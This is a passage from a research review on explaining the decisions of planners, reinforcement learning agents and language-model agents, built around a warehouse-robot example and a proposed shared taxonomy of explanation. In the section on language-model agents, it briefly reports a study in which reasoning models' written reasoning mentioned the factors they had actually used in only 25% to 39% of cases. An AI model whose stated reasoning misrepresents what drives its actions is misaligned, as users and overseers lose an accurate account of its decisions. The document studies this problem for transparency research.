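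If a network supplies the values at the ends of the search tree's branches, as in Go programs, the tree can show which futures the search compared but not why the network rated one position above another. Explaining those ratings would also require a method from reinforcement learning.

### Causes in a Markov decision process

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed et al., 2022) applies the formal theory of cause and effect to Markov decision processes. It treats the quantities that determine a decision as variables in a causal model and looks for the ones that caused the decision. The same framework can therefore give several kinds of explanation for one action.

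For the warehouse robot, the unfolded arm is a cause of taking the long corridor, because with a folded arm the short corridor would have taken 4 minutes. The folding time is also a cause, because with a 1-minute fold the short corridor would have taken 5 minutes. The user could ask for whichever kind of cause she finds helpful. Unlike Madumal and colleagues, Nashed and colleagues don't need a hand-drawn causal graph, but they do need the whole MDP. They give both exact and approximate methods, and their experiments with people favoured the approach.

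### Agents built on language models

Agents built on language models are the newest test of the claim. Such an agent reads an instruction, writes out its reasoning and often a plan, calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, and reads the results before it continues. Developers train the underlying models partly by reinforcement learning. Language models already help people ask planners questions, but explaining an agent built on one is a different problem.

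An agent that writes out its plan doesn't necessarily explain its actions, because the text may not match what determines them. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the factors they had used in only 25% to 39% of cases. A planner's plan does not have this problem, because the robot carries out that same plan.

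From their experiment with job advertisements and airline bookings, Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that feature attribution, though stable for single predictions (a rank correlation of 0.86), can't reliably diagnose failures in agent runs, while checks of the execution trace can. (The trace is the log of what the agent did and what came back.)

The comparison was uneven, because attribution saw only the six marks that the checks produced for each run. The checks also have weaknesses of their own:

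- A marked fault need not be the cause of a failure. Runs marked for incorrect use of a tool succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the rest.
- On a second set of 33 web-research tasks, the agent chose the wrong tool in 48% of failed runs and in no successful ones. Only two runs succeeded, so this says little.
- Chaduvula and colleagues did not test whether the marks matched faults that someone had identified independently.

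Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why attribution should fail. The Shapley value compares what happens with and without each contributor, but an agent without its perception module can't do anything. If an agent needs both perception and planning to succeed, the Shapley value gives each half the credit, whichever was at fault in a failed run. This is a good objection to dividing credit among an agent's modules, but it doesn't rule out scoring parts of the input at a single step, or features of a state, as Beechey and colleagues do in reinforcement learning.

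*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's log into an explanation for ordinary users. The system splits the user's request into requirements. At each step it checks whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled and whether the log contains evidence that it is, and it records any mismatch in a report. If a language-model robot set off down the short corridor without checking its arm, the report would show that it had treated "the arm is folded" as settled without evidence. The report also shows when the agent has the evidence but doesn't act on it. A language model then writes a short account based only on the report.

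For 32 runs, a person wrote reference reports directly from the logs. The system's reports matched 82% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6% when the same language model filled in the same form from a single prompt. The gap is large, but the scoring was strict (any error in an entry made the whole entry wrong), the language model was small, and the reference used the system's own categories. People also compared the system's final accounts of 26 runs with ones the language model had written straight from the log, using four criteria. They preferred the system's account in 80 comparisons and the language model's in one, and rated the two equal in 23. All the tasks involved answering questions with tools, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of work.

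In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) examine the internal activity of an agent's network to find the step at which a run goes wrong. In one example, an agent in a simulated house has to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It first searches sensibly nearby, then goes to a drawer that doesn't exist. The system scores each step by letting the agent continue from it many times and checking the outcomes. If 8 out of 10 continuations succeed from one step and 1 out of 10 from the next, the agent probably went wrong in between. Kaur and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to recognise good and bad steps from the network's internal activity, and these were highly accurate.

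### Whether the new work builds on the old

These four papers describe problems that planning and reinforcement learning researchers have studied for years, but they hardly use those fields' explanation methods.

| Paper | Explanation work it cites from planning or reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Chaduvula and colleagues | one study of SHAP in reinforcement learning, out of 49 references |
| Vineis and colleagues | none, out of 24 references |
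| Zhu and colleagues | one survey of interpretable reinforcement learning, for general points about language models and perception |
| Kaur and colleagues | none in its review of related work |

Four papers are a small sample, and others may do better, but the pattern is notable because the overlap is so close. Kaur and colleagues describe the agent's task as a type of MDP, and their score for a step is close to what reinforcement learning researchers call its value, but they don't use that field's methods of explanation. Vineis and colleagues report mismatches between action and evidence that would be familiar to anyone who programs BDI agents. They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously proposed a framework for making the decisions of agentic AI transparent to end users, which can only be true if "agentic AI" excludes agents that are not built on language models.

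Some of the older methods look usable as they stand. The search for preconditions mainly requires a simulator that researchers can restart, and many test environments for language-model agents are simulators of this kind. If a booking tool can't change the cheapest tickets and a customer asks why the agent didn't change hers, the system could try the tool on many bookings and find that it works only for flexible fares. Researchers could also use temporal logic to check every log against a rule such as "never cancel a booking before the customer confirms", without relying on a language model's judgement. Neither method faces an obvious technical barrier, but both need someone to define the concepts, and nobody has shown that either would work well here.

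### Which crossings succeeded

The search for preconditions has the best evidence of success, because people who received its explanations solved a task faster. Logic checks on a search tree also work, although the only evidence is ratings. In both cases a simulator replaces the written task model, which suggests that the division between the fields matters less than whether someone can run the task forward from a chosen state. Landmark summaries and causal explanations for MDPs were also transferred successfully, but both still need the full task model, so they are more useful for planning systems than for learning systems.

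The transfer of model reconciliation to reinforcement learning has stalled, partly because learned decisions may not be optimal. Baier and colleagues are right that the method can run on a learned agent, but its central guarantee therefore doesn't always hold. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the rest of the delay well. Since 2020, researchers have had a way to express a learner's task in the user's own terms, and they could have used reconciliation for learned policies that are close to optimal.

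Researchers have hardly begun to apply the older methods to language-model agents, and the four papers don't report any failed attempts. The successful transfers also came from a small group of researchers. Sreedharan is an author of the claim and of three of the methods described here, and Baier is an author of the claim and of the work on tree search.

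## Why the fields have stayed apart

The claim that these fields are needlessly separate comes mostly from researchers who want to unite them. In their report on the Dagstuhl seminar, Baier and colleagues write that planning, reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems and argumentation have often produced "ad hoc solutions to specific problems", using terms and concepts that each field developed in isolation. In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues add that working in narrow subfields has driven progress within each one but hindered the transfer of methods between them. They think part of the problem is that very few people consider the fields as a whole.

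These researchers know the literature well, but their view of it is incomplete. The seminar report names multi-agent systems and argumentation among the isolated fields, yet neither had its own working group. Vasileiou, who has published on argumentative dialogues, took part in the planning group. None of the overview's 42 references has a title about argumentation or belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents.

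### What citations show

There are few independent measurements of how separate the fields are. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, assembled 5,199 papers and analysed who cites whom. He writes that the communities involved "do not often interact or share venues", but he gives this as a reason the papers are hard to collect, not as a finding. His analysis compares whole sciences, such as computer science and psychology. A planning paper that cites a reinforcement learning paper counts as computer science citing itself, so we can't tell from his figures whether those two fields are isolated from each other.

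His search terms also favour work on classifiers, since they include "saliency" and "feature attribution" but nothing specific to planning or argumentation. He did find that none of the ten computer science papers cited most often by computer science research on explanation is about planning, reinforcement learning or argumentation, and that the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP top the list. This confirms that work on classifiers dominates, but does not show how often the smaller fields cite each other.

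An older citation study covered 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cite them. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) reports the study's observation that few researchers were applying classical AI methods to interpretability. Classical AI usually includes planning and logic, so the study hints at a gap between symbolic methods and machine learning, but not between planning and argumentation.

Low overlap between the reference lists of surveys from different fields is little evidence of isolation without a comparison within each field, because two short lists on the same subject can also have little in common. For example, *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) cites 41 works, of which only two are among the overview's 42: the survey by Milani and colleagues and the racing-car programs by Verma and colleagues. Even the overview's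 passage on reinforcement learning, which cites 11 works on explanation, shares only those two with the paper.

### Separate workshops, test problems and funding

One possible reason the fields have stayed apart is that their researchers meet, publish and test their methods in different places, so they don't learn about each other's work. Each field has its own workshop on explanation.

| Field | Workshop | Edition | Held with |
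|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | HAXP | 9th, June 2026 | ICAPS, the main planning conference |
| Multi-agent systems | EXTRAAMAS | 8th, May 2026 | AAMAS, a conference on agents |
| Argumentation | ArgXAI | 3rd, October 2025 | ECAI, a general AI conference |
| Reinforcement learning | InterpPol | 1st, August 2024 | Reinforcement Learning Conference |

*Call for Papers* (Vasileiou, 2026) announced the planning workshop's ninth edition, so the workshop probably began in 2018, if it has run every year. The multi-agent workshop has run since 2019, according to EXTRAAMAS. The argumentation workshop is small. The *Preface* to its latest proceedings (Kampik, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports six accepted papers out of eight submissions. When Kohler and colleagues founded the reinforcement learning workshop, they knew of only one earlier venue devoted to explaining such systems. They named the lack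 of definitions and of a common paradigm as the biggest challenge in interpretable reinforcement learning, so that field was itself hardly unified.

Planning and reinforcement learning are also separate in general, not only in their work on explanation. A workshop meant to bring them together started in 2020 and reached its tenth edition in 2026. The announcement, ICAPS's *Workshop on Bridging the Gap Between AI Planning and (Reinforcement) Learning (PRL)*, describes the two communities as "somewhat unaware of each other" on specific problems and techniques. ICAPS used nearly the same sentence in 2020, so the organisers may have reused it, and a workshop created to bridge a gap has a reason to say the gap exists. But if the parent fields are separate, researchers on explanation could inherit that separation without choosing it.

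The workshops are open to work from other fields, however. The planning workshop now lists reinforcement learning in its scope. The programme in ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026) includes a talk by Keane, one of the Dagstuhl organisers, and a paper on counterfactual policies co-written by Saulières, who surveyed explainable reinforcement learning. The multi-agent workshop invites papers on explainable planning and on argumentation, and its 2025 proceedings, *Explainable, Trustworthy, and Responsible AI and Multi-Agent Systems*, have a section on reinforcement learning.

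Separate venues may affect who reads a paper, but they have not stopped ideas from moving between fields. Several well-known methods first appeared at another field's conference. Amir and Amir presented their clips of reinforcement learning agents at a multi-agent conference. Khan and colleagues presented their explanations of Markov decision processes (MDPs) at the planning conference ICAPS in 2009, and reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea ten years later.

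The fields also use different test problems. Kohler and colleagues recommend OCAtari, a version of the Atari games that represents the screen as objects, and GymDSSAT, which turns a crop-growth simulation into a reinforcement learning task. Planning researchers more often use rover missions or parcel deliveries that come with a written task model. The difference is partly habit, but a planner that needs a written task model also can't start on an Atari game until someone writes down the rules. Planning and reinforcement learning do share some test problems, such as Sokoban, the puzzle that Sreedharan and colleagues used in their search for preconditions. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it "a classic planning problem" and uses it to test learners.

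The last institutional cause is funding. DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a toolkit that collects its results. According to the 2026 overview, the programme shaped the priorities of the whole field. In 2016, Gunning divided the work into "Explainable Learners" and a psychological model of explanation, which left little room for planners that do not learn. This could help explain why planning and reinforcement learning developed separately, but not why planning and argumentation did, since the programme focused on neither.

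### The case for real differences

The other, technical account is that the fields developed different methods because their systems provide different information, mainly a written task model in planning and often only a network in reinforcement learning. Baier and colleagues partly accept this account, writing in their seminar report that each group may face unique challenges. The disagreement is about how much of the separation these differences explain.

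Differences in users explain little of the separation between planning and reinforcement learning, because work in both fields addresses developers as well as other users. The topics that the planning group at Dagstuhl wanted to explain included search trees, heuristics and the reasons for replanning, which mainly interest developers. The reinforcement learning group listed developers, domain experts and non-experts as users. Kohler and colleagues want to find misaligned behaviour, which is a developer's concern, but they also mention applications in healthcare and call for a user-centred approach.

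The other reason Baier and colleagues give for a field's choice of problems is that the field finds them pressing. This reason is not clearly technical either, because researchers learn what is pressing partly from their colleagues, reviewers and test problems. It could therefore support the institutional account just as well.

The remaining difference is the task model, but it doesn't cleanly separate planning from reinforcement learning. Some planners compute policies for MDPs, and some learners build a model of their environment. MuZero, for example, learns a model and uses it to search through possible futures before each move. But that model is a neural network. If the warehouse robot had one, it might correctly predict that the robot would get stuck in the short corridor, but nobody could look up the reason in it.

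The institutional account fits two cases better than the view that available information determined which methods each field developed. Researchers on MDP planning produced few summaries of whole policies, as Baier and colleagues observed, although on the information view they should have produced many, as reinforcement learning researchers did. Planning, BDI agents and argumentation have different workshops and mostly different methods, although on the same view they should be close to each other, because all three usually work with written symbols.

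Technical differences better explain why some methods stayed within reinforcement learning, such as saliency maps and decision trees that imitate a network. Reinforcement learning researchers developed these methods to interpret neural networks. A classical planner has no neural network, so its developers did not need them.

### Learned agents that form plans

Recent studies weaken the technical account further, because they found plans inside Sokoban-playing agents that had no task model. In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Learners without a task model solved fewer than 60% of the levels in 2017, even after a billion training steps. DRC, a network design from 2019, does much better. It repeats its internal computation several times before each move, and it solves more levels when researchers give it extra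 time before its first move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model-free agent plans. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's activity at each square of the board. The probes predicted whether the agent would next enter the square, and from which direction, and whether it would next push a box off the square, and in which direction. They did far better than similar classifiers given only the board. Together, the probes' predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, although some routes had gaps.

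To test whether these routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the agent's internal activity by adding the pattern for "never" on squares of the short route and the pattern for the first step of the long one. They counted the change as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type and tried the change in each of the network's three layers. As a control, they repeated the experiment with patterns from untrained probes.

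| Route changed | Success with trained probes | Success with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that the network holds a plan and acts on it. However, the control results for the agent's own path had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across probes, so an arbitrary disturbance sometimes sent the agent the long way too. There is less evidence that the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, which Bush and colleagues also require of planning. That evidence comes mainly from examples in which the agent drops a blocked route and forms one that works.

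Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a DRC network builds its plan. Its memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each with one number per square of the board. They identified 59 that store the plan. For example, a high number in one channel means a box on that square will move right. When they erased what these 59 channels remembered from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain this difference, because erasing 37 of the plan channels at random lowered it by 41.3%.

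The network's weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last steps, so another path can replace it. The weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a task model. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

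A warehouse robot with such a network might have a negative value at the entrance to the short corridor whenever its arm is unfolded. If changing that value made the robot take the other route, a researcher could tell the user that the corridor requires a folded arm and that this requirement influenced the robot's choice. The search for preconditions in a simulator can establish only the first of these facts.

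It is unclear how many learned agents plan in this way. Sokoban rewards planning, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes plans easier to find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in another type of network playing Sokoban. But they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Which differences remain

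The Sokoban studies show that an agent trained without a task model can learn part of one, but what it learns is still harder for people to read than a planner's model. A planner can print its plan and the rules behind it, while the researchers needed probes, interventions and a detailed study of the weights to recover similar information from a network that plays one puzzle. Even then, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

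Explanations of a learned agent's decisions are also harder to check, because researchers have to show by experiment that the stated reason influenced the network's decision. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore had good reason to develop their own methods and tests.

Learned decisions may also be flawed, which is one reason model reconciliation has stalled in reinforcement learning. Planners differ only in degree, since they too return imperfect plans when a problem is too hard to solve optimally.

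These differences would justify some specialised methods, but they don't explain why researchers with similar problems and information so rarely use each other's work. The institutional account explains this more convincingly, although the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial.

### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

A citation study could test the two accounts by sorting papers by where they appeared and by what their methods need, such as a written task model, a simulator or access to a network. Researchers could then check whether venue or method requirements better predict which papers cite each other. *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (2024) offers a suitable technique, which groups papers into communities and measures how likely recent communities are to cite older ones.

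Papers that explain policies computed by MDP planners would best show whether the technical or the institutional account is right. They often appear at the same conferences as classical planning papers, but what they explain is closer to what reinforcement learning papers explain. If the technical account is right, they should frequently cite reinforcement learning work on summarising policies. If the institutional account is right, they should mostly cite other planning papers, even where the reinforcement learning work is more relevant.

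Joint workshops provide another test. If a lack of contact keeps the fields apart, researchers who attend should cite the other field more often afterwards. Attendees are probably already interested in both fields, so the study would have to compare the change in their citations with the change among similar researchers who did not attend. If citations rose only for methods that work with the information both fields have, contact and technical differences would both matter.

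## A shared taxonomy of explanation: the proposals and the objections

Researchers who want to unite these fields have proposed a shared taxonomy, which would sort explanations by what they explain, whom they are for, how a system produces them and how to judge them. In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues call it one of the "critical next steps". Participants in the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar had already drafted a first sketch.

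### The Dagstuhl sketch

To draft the taxonomy, the seminar's 27 participants formed groups for planning, reinforcement learning, robotics and cognitive science. Each group answered five questions: what sequential decision making is, what needs explaining, how to explain it, how to measure success, and what sets it apart from other AI. The organisers then merged the answers.

Baier and colleagues count multi-agent systems and argumentation among the isolated fields. Neither had its own group, but related ideas came up in other groups. A mixed group that included cognitive scientists considered the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework relevant, and the planning group listed dialogue as a way to deliver explanations.

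The merged definition covers any agent whose choices are connected over time and serve a goal, objective or reward. Each choice may depend on what the agent did before, what it observes now and what it expects later.

The reinforcement learning group used a narrower definition, which required an environment whose state can change. Its example was a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Under this definition, the gambler is making sequential decisions only if the payouts drift over time. But the gambler also learns from earlier plays when the payouts are fixed, so the merged definition seems to include both cases. The warehouse robot satisfies both definitions, but the choice between them would affect which papers a shared taxonomy has to cover.

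The sketch has three targets of explanation:

- **The decision sequence:** the actions, states and goals, and whatever influenced them, such as the reward function or past events.
- **The algorithm:** how the system searches or learns.
- **The environment:** the task model or the real world, how the system formed its model, and any mismatch between the two.

These are close to the plan, algorithm and task model that Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguished for planning in 2020. The planning group at Dagstuhl, which included Sreedharan, proposed the same three. The merged version mainly widens them, so that a plan becomes any sequence of decisions and the task model becomes an environment that includes the real world.

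The organisers also listed what a program must do to produce an explanation:

1. Select what to explain, such as the rule about the short corridor.
2. Take account of the task, such as whether the system is predicting an outcome or presenting alternatives.
3. Represent what the user needs to know, including her role and her reason for asking.
4. Determine the AI system's own goals.
5. Identify other relevant circumstances, such as her expertise or the time of day.
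6. Choose an effective way to explain.

This list sets out requirements without giving a method for meeting them. The third step, for example, requires a model of the user, and the seminar's roadmap still lists learning such a model as an open question. The list also omits what information the program can access, whether that is a written task model, a simulator or a network's weights. This factor mattered most when researchers moved methods between fields.

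The reinforcement learning group, which also proposed the two axes of locality, had a scheme with three components. The agent produces actions in response to its state and the last observation. The environment produces observations in response to its state and the last action. The task describes the agent's goal. Combining the components gives other things to explain. For example, the question "Which corridor would the robot take if it had to save battery?" changes the task and keeps the agent and environment fixed. The merged sketch has no separate place for the task. It puts goals under the decision sequence and mentions rewards both there and under the environment.

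### Three earlier schemes

Pat Langley, an AI researcher who took part in the seminar, uses "explainable agency" for a system's ability to explain, when asked, the choices behind its activities. He distinguishes structural, preference and process explanations. On a natural reading, the warehouse robot would give a structural explanation by citing the need for a folded arm, a preference explanation by comparing 6 minutes with 7, and a process explanation by describing its search.

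Čyras and colleagues list four abilities that explainable agency requires. One is explaining how events departed from the plan and how the agent adapted, for instance when a pallet blocks the long corridor and the robot turns back. The Dagstuhl participants left changes of plan as one of their open questions.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, start from what the user needs to know. They use three levels of situation awareness from research on human factors:

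- **Perception:** the robot's arm is unfolded.
- **Comprehension:** the short corridor requires a folded arm, so that route would take 7 minutes.
- **Projection:** if the arm is folded next time, the robot will take the short corridor.

Researchers can also use the levels to decide what to measure. In an established test of situation awareness, they freeze a scenario and question the person about it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* reports a version adapted for explainable AI, in which 100 people answered questions about replays of drives in Las Vegas. Sanneman was in the mixed group at Dagstuhl, which built its proposal on SAFE-AI. The list of six steps keeps SAFE-AI's attention to role and context.

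Čyras and colleagues sort explanations by the question they answer. An attributive explanation gives the reasons for a system's outcome. A contrastive one explains why the system did not produce a different outcome, or shows whether different input would have changed the result. An actionable one describes what the user can do to get the outcome she wants. For the warehouse user, that might be "fold my arm before loading me, and I will take the short corridor".

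The 2020 survey by Čyras and colleagues covers planning, argumentation and some reinforcement learning, so it includes one of the fields without a group at Dagstuhl. Its categories, which Čyras and colleagues describe as loose, are hard to apply consistently. They call the causal models that Madumal and colleagues built for reinforcement learning attributive in one section and contrastive in another. They also call model reconciliation contrastive because it contrasts the system's model with the user's. This is a broader use of the word than Miller's, in which a contrastive question compares two outcomes.

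### Sorting the warehouse explanations

The table applies the three Dagstuhl targets to explanations from all four fields.

| Field | Explanation | Target | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | "The short corridor requires a folded arm." | environment | the aim is to correct the user's belief |
| Planning | "Your route takes 7 minutes and mine takes 6." | decision sequence | none |
| Reinforcement learning | "The long corridor adds 2 minutes of driving and saves 3 of folding." | decision sequence or environment | rewards appear under both |
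| Reinforcement learning | "I take the short corridor when my arm is folded." | decision sequence | none |
| Multi-agent systems (BDI) | "My arm was not folded, and I preferred the long corridor." | decision sequence or environment | the belief is a reason for the action and also part of the robot's picture of the world |
| Multi-agent systems | "A second robot was blocking the short corridor." | environment | the second robot makes decisions too |
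| Argumentation | "You say my arm is folded, but my sensor reports that it isn't." | environment | the two sides disagree about the facts |

The sketch is broad enough to place all seven explanations, but two fit under more than one target, and three others have a target that leaves out something important.

The first is the user's belief. Suppose one user doesn't know that the short corridor requires a folded arm, and another knows this but thinks folding takes 1 minute. They ask the same question about the same trip but need different corrections, and the environment is the target of both. The difference appears only in the third step of the list, as part of what the user needs to know. The planning group's notes include models of the user and of other agents among the things to explain, but the merged description of the environment leaves both out.

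The dispute about the arm is harder to fit into the six steps, which describe a program that works out an explanation and delivers it. There is no step in which the user objects or the program discovers that it was wrong. If the sensor is faulty, the robot should change its own belief, as the assistive robot that Besch and colleagues built can do. The seminar's organisers called for explanations that users can contest, so the omission seems to be an oversight.

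The reinforcement learning group's scheme has only one agent, so the second robot counts as part of the environment. That works if the user only wants to know why the corridor was unavailable. But a manager who asks why both robots needed it at the same time wants an explanation of each robot's sequence of decisions and how the two interact.

Two of these three difficulties concern fields that had no group, and specialists from those fields would probably have raised them. The third, the problem with the user's belief, comes from planning, which had a group.

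### What has appeared since

Nobody appears to have published the unified taxonomy that Baier and colleagues called for, and researchers have continued to produce schemes for narrower areas. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) covers agents that must obey rules and incur penalties for breaking them. Its explanations have the form "the agent did this because otherwise something undesirable would have happened". It also adds slightly to the vocabulary problem, because "policy" here means a set of rules the agent must follow, whereas in reinforcement learning it means a learner's way of choosing actions.

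The robotics review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) starts, like model reconciliation, from a mismatch between the robot's model and the user's.

ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification for explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025. Its "property taxonomy" covers the audience's needs, the form of an explanation, the technical approach and its constraints. The specification applies to AI systems in general, including those that plan or learn their behaviour, but neither planning nor reinforcement learning appears in its headings. In the introduction, the committee acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and describes its own taxonomy as non-exhaustive.

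The definitions in a March draft from ISO/IEC (2025) only partly fit sequential decisions. "Behaviour" can include a relationship among several decisions, but a "local" explanation concerns a single prediction. The draft defines a "decision" as whatever the system produces from a given input, so a planner's whole route could count as one decision, while a learned policy that chooses one action at a time would make several on the same route. An explanation of the whole route could therefore be local for the planner but not for the learned policy.

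The draft does distinguish rationales from justifications, which all four fields could use. A rationale identifies what actually affected the system's decision, such as the belief that made a BDI robot rule out the short corridor. A justification gives information that would be sufficient to make that decision, whether or not the system used it. The folded-arm rule, which a program finds by experimenting in a simulator, is a justification for the learned robot's choice. The merged Dagstuhl categories do not separate the two, although a user who mistakes a justification for a rationale may wrongly predict what a learned robot will do next.

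### The case for a shared scheme

Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed existing surveys to build a taxonomy for the wider field. They argue that people need a taxonomy to grasp the range of methods, compare them and choose the right one for their use. *Position* (2026) offers some evidence that choosing is difficult. In a survey with 34 responses, researchers reported 40 methods, and 23.5% of them had not known which method to choose. The sample is small and the survey was not about sequential decisions, but people explaining plans and policies face a similar choice.

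A scheme can also reveal missing work. In 2020 Čyras and colleagues found no actionable explanations in planning. Fouilhé and colleagues now compute corrections that answer questions such as "How could I cook?", and these would fit that category. There is no sign that the classification prompted the newer work. The gap existed partly because Čyras and colleagues counted "excuses" as contrastive, even though an excuse also identifies a change that would make the user's task solvable.

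The seminar offers a better example of how a shared scheme could help researchers. One group discussed when a system should explain itself without being asked, and suggested doing so at "critical decision points", where the possible next states differ greatly in value. HIGHLIGHTS, which the group's references don't include, already uses a very similar criterion to select clips: the best and worst actions must differ most in value. A taxonomy that recorded how methods select moments to explain could have pointed the group to this algorithm, which researchers had already tested with people.

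Researchers could also use a shared scheme to decide which results they can fairly compare. A common test suite such as the proposed xAI gym would need to record which question each method answers.

### The objections

One objection is that explanations depend too much on context to be classified. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) argues that they are "always for someone, about something". For example, "the short corridor requires a folded arm" answers the warehouse user's question but gives no new information to the engineer who wrote the rule. The Dagstuhl participants themselves agreed that no single kind of explanation suits everyone.

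In principle, a taxonomy can meet the objection by recording the context. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separates what someone explains, to whom, by what means and for what purpose. The right means then depends on the other three. But the number of combinations grows quickly as properties are added. Five properties with four possible values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and most would contain no methods.

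Another objection is that new taxonomies keep appearing without converging. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, most of them about explaining machine learning models. He found four ways of building a taxonomy: by how a method works, by what it produces, by several independent properties, or by a mixture of these. He concluded that the subject is too broad and complex for a single useful taxonomy.

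Some of the disagreements he found are only verbal. One paper puts LIME under "surrogate models" and another under "explanation by simplification", which are two names for the same category. Others are real. Two taxonomies both distinguish methods that alter the input from methods that use a network's gradients or structure, but they classify DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients in opposite ways. The rival classifications of reward decomposition show that reinforcement learning has the same problem.

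New schemes keep appearing. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes one for saliency maps alone. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) sorts methods by their assumptions about what an explanation is, and suggests the result is closer to a thesaurus than a taxonomy because it records how methods justify, reject or build on one another.

Some of this variety is harmless, because the schemes classify different things. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) notes that the taxonomies it reviews, including Speith's, do not cover the types of explanation that users need. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) therefore classifies needs instead of methods, using 2,185 reviews in which people wanted something explained. A list of needs and a list of methods need not match, and a developer could use both. But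 a difference in purpose does not justify the disagreement when two schemes apply nearly the same distinction and reach opposite results.

Speith did not conclude that researchers should give up. He proposed three aids:

- a combined taxonomy, which records several properties of each method and lets a method belong to more than one category
- a searchable database of methods classified in this way
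- a decision tree of questions that leads a developer to a suitable method

The combined taxonomy is partly open to his own objection, since it adds a twelfth scheme to the eleven. But it lets a method belong to more than one category, which would resolve the double classifications in the warehouse table. It also lists arguments as a form of output, which the merged Dagstuhl sketch does not. The database may be the most useful of the three, because classifying hundreds of real methods would quickly expose unclear definitions. The Dagstuhl participants recorded what each field considers important but did not classify published methods.

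The last objection is that a scheme broad enough for every field may be uninformative. The Dagstuhl sketch is vulnerable to this because its first target includes every aspect of the decision sequence and the factors behind it, so most of the methods described in earlier sections fit there. Knowing that a saliency map and a comparison of two plans both explain "the decision sequence" doesn't help anyone choose between them. The organisers aimed for this level of abstraction and expected each field to add its own concepts. That is a reasonable way to begin, but most of the practical value would then have to come from those additions.

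### What a taxonomy would have to achieve

A useful taxonomy should first let different people classify methods the same way. The raw agreement rate can mislead when one category is very large. Suppose two researchers independently sort 100 methods, and each puts 80 under the decision sequence, 10 under the algorithm and 10 under the environment. If they sorted at random in those proportions, they would still be expected to agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of methods. If they actually agreed on 80%, they would have achieved only (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 41%, of the possible improvement over chance. The researchers should come from different fields, since people who trained together may share assumptions that the written definitions leave out.

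The taxonomy should also help people choose an explanation method. An experiment could give developers a set of cases, such as a user who doubts a robot's route or an engineer looking for a fault. Half the developers would get the taxonomy, and the other half would get a list describing each method in one sentence. Researchers would then try the chosen methods on real users and measure what those users learned. If the two groups chose equally well, the taxonomy might still be useful for organising a survey, but not for the practical purpose Schwalbe and Finzel describe.

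The most demanding test of a taxonomy is whether it can be used to predict which methods will work on a new kind of agent. A taxonomy that recorded what each method needs, such as a task model or a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, should make this possible. Language-model agents would be a good test case because researchers have hardly begun to apply the older methods to them. The predictions would have to be made before the experiments and be more accurate than guesses based on each method's field of origin.
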